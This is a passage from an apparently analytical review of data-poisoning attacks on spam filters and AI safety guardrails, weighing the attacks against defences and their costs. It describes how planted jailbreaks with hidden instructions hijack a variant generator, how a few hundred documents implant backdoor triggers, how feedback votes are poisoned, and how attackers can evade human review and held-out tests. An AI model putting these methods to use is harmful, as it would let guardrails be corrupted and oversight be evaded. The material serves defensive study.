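Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that rejects training messages that make the filter worse. For each new message, it trains a small filter on 20 other messages, with and without the new one, and compares the results on 50 more. It repeats this five times with different samples and discards the new message if it causes too many extra errors. In a preliminary test, the defence caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

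But it couldn't distinguish the targeted attack from ordinary spam, because the 50 test messages didn't include the competitor's bid, which hadn't arrived yet. The method would also be slow for a modern guardrail. SpamBayes only has to count words, but Sangfor's guardrail takes about six hours to train, so testing 30 examples one after another would take more than a week.

A defence that reset the filter's thresholds after each attack worked less well. It stopped SpamBayes from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but SpamBayes then labelled almost all the actual spam "unsure".

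### Attempts to retrain Gmail's filter

Spammers have tried to poison real filters in the opposite direction, so that more spam gets through. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described spammers who used bots to cast "not spam" votes from large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google's Bursztein (2018) describes similar attempts against Gmail. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no figures for how many reports the spammers filed or how much the filter changed, so this is good evidence that attackers try to poison filters, but not that they succeed.

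People also misuse feedback to harm others. In 2017, users of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein therefore advises operators never to let reports alone trigger a penalty. If a guardrail learned directly from complaints, people could similarly turn it against a company or subject they disliked.

### How few planted examples are enough?

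The most direct evidence about guardrails comes from Huang and colleagues, who attacked rapid response, which turns each observed jailbreak into many training examples. They updated Llama Guard 4 on 3,000 generated attacks and 3,000 harmless requests from WildChat. As in the SpamBayes study, the attacker could add harmful examples but couldn't change labels or harmless examples.

The attacker hid instructions in the submitted jailbreaks. These instructions took over the model that writes the variants and made it write the training examples the attacker wanted. The attacker needed to plant only 18 jailbreaks to control up to 1% of the training set.

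In one test, the poisoned guardrail blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. On average, it blocked 78% of questions on the subject the attacker had chosen and about 5% on others. In another test, where the attack aimed to let harmful requests through, the guardrail missed 96% of those that included a phrase the attacker had chosen.

Other studies have poisoned the guarded model instead of its guardrail. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training text to make a model produce gibberish whenever it read a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only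 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted examples in fine-tuning data to make models answer harmful requests. The number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They didn't test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

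In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) poisoned a guarded model through ordinary user feedback. The attacker could only write prompts and vote the answers up or down. About 100 planted votes measurably increased how often a small model chose false financial news in a multiple-choice test. Even when the planted votes were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without planted votes.

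The attack was much weaker at making the model repeat false claims in its own words. In a preliminary test, only 16% of answers contained the false claim, even though half of the 10,000 votes were planted. Making the model write insecure code was easier, and it did so in 60% of answers when 200 of the 2,000 votes were planted. A guardrail usually chooses between "allow" and "block", so the multiple-choice result may better predict its behavior, but neither study tested a guardrail.

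Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest votes don't dilute the planted ones because most honest votes are about other subjects. The planted votes all push the model in one direction, and few honest votes push it back. The rare word in the SpamBayes example is vulnerable for much the same reason. Collecting more honest feedback therefore helps only if some of it covers the subject under attack.

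### Random errors and coordinated ones

LiSA still did well when a fifth of its reports were reversed at random, but errors in real reports may be correlated, as Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LiSA*. An attacker can submit false reports that all agree, unlike random errors, which often contradict one another.

Suppose $n$ reports support a new rule and none oppose it. Let $e$ be the chance that an honest report is wrong, and let $c$ be the chance that all the reports come from one attacker who wants a false rule. Compared with the odds before any reports arrived, the reports multiply the odds that the rule is right by

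$$\frac{(1-c)(1-e)^n}{c+(1-c)e^n}.$$

If $e$ is 20%, ten matching reports multiply the odds by about a million when there are no attackers, but by only about 11 when there is a 1% chance of an attacker.

Twenty matching reports would be even weaker evidence than ten, multiplying the odds by about 1.1. If honest users are wrong a fifth of the time, twenty of them will rarely all agree, so complete agreement starts to suggest an attack. But LiSA's test only counts reports, so its score would rise from 0.76 with ten to 0.87 with twenty.

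If an operator treated complete agreement as suspicious, an attacker could add a few dissenting reports. Unlike random errors, an attacker's false examples can also adapt to the system. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) notes that when a system keeps learning from feedback, an attacker can watch how it changes and adjust the next batch of false examples.

### What the defences cost

AdaptiveGuard can update itself in 0.6 seconds partly because it learns from flagged inputs without anyone checking them first. Defences against poisoning usually slow such updates down.

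Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that the human check that protects Sangfor's system from planted examples takes about two hours per threat. A two-hour delay would let through fewer than two more harmful requests on a service that misses 20 a day, but about 170 more on one that misses 2,000.

But an attack can be real and still be unsafe to learn from. The jailbreaks that Huang and colleagues planted did work, so a reviewer who tested them would have had good reason to accept them. The reviewer would also need to check the training examples generated from them. Reading all 4,000 examples in one of Sangfor's batches would take about 33 hours at thirty seconds each, twice as long as a normal update. Reading a random 200 would take under two hours. If 1% of the batch were planted, that sample would include at least one planted example 87% of the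 time.

The reviewer would still have to recognise a poisoned example. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of the poisoning of guarded models, the planted examples looked harmless to the researchers and got past AI judges that had been told how the attack worked. The researchers recommend auditing the model after training, since inspecting the data isn't enough.

Software can do some of the review faster. When Huang and colleagues had a language model screen submitted jailbreaks for hidden instructions, it missed about 10% of the planted jailbreaks and rejected about 4% of the genuine ones. At that rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 jailbreaks to get 18 through, and the operator might notice the rejections. It worked even better to have a model trained to resist prompt injection write the variants, which cut false alarms on law questions from 98% to zero. But Huang and colleagues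 didn't adapt their attacks to either defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

Limits on each account stop an attacker from filing hundreds of reports from one account, but attackers can use many accounts. Bursztein writes that such limits, which are common across the industry, have helped create a busy black market in accounts. Limits also make a guardrail slower to learn from honest reports. If only one lawyer in a company knows about a confidentiality agreement, a guardrail that needs reports from five people may never learn the rule. An operator could give trusted experts' reports more weight, but that would make their accounts more valuable to steal.

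Tests on held-out examples, which the guardrail hasn't trained on, can catch broad damage before an update goes live. Google advises requiring good results on a curated set of attacks and ordinary content, and comparing the old and new classifiers on the same traffic. *Persona Guardrail* separates the examples used to propose changes from those used to test them, and keeps all variants of an attack campaign in the same group. Otherwise, a campaign could influence both a change and the test used to approve it.

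A targeted attack can still pass. Suppose a poisoned guardrail blocks every question about one company, and one request in 10,000 mentions that company. A test set of 1,000 ordinary requests would probably contain no such question. Running the new version silently on a million live requests would reveal about 100 changed verdicts, but a small service might need months to receive that many. Even this comparison may not reveal a weakness that depends on a secret phrase, because the attacker can wait until after the release to use it.

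Reversible updates limit the damage once someone notices it. Sangfor can discard a bad version, but the poisoned examples stay in the data that later versions train on. If the company discovers the poisoning several rounds later, it has to find and remove the bad examples and retrain. Until the new version is ready, it must either keep using the poisoned guardrail or go back to an older one that lacks protection against newer threats.

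Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid-response system can't combine fast learning, good generalisation and resistance to poisoning. Their experiments show that the present design lacks that resistance, but don't prove that every design must lack it. The model that resisted prompt injection stopped one of their attacks without a slow human check, although they suspect that a model specialised in resisting injection would write worse variants.

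### Attackers can study builder-written data

Developers' red-team attacks are harder to poison because outsiders can't normally add to them. An attacker could still infiltrate the contractors who write them, a risk that Souly and colleagues mention for fine-tuning data in general. Chat logs and contests are more exposed because they accept text from almost anyone.

Attackers can read public training data, so they can look for kinds of attack that it leaves out, or train a copy of the guardrail and practise on that. Criminals already do something similar with antivirus software. Bursztein describes black-market services that test malicious files against all the antivirus programs and disguise the files until no program detects them, sometimes with a warranty.

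An attacker who knows which public data the defender uses can also make poisoning harder to notice. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues tried to make a guardrail block harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT. When they built the planted examples from unrelated text, the guardrail also blocked 48% of questions that mentioned Claude, which might have alerted the operator. When they built them from WildChat, the source of the defender's own harmless examples, the guardrail blocked 19% of the Claude questions and still blocked 98% of the ChatGPT questions.

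Developers can make such attacks harder by keeping their training data private. But then other researchers can't check the data for gaps or use it to improve their own guardrails.
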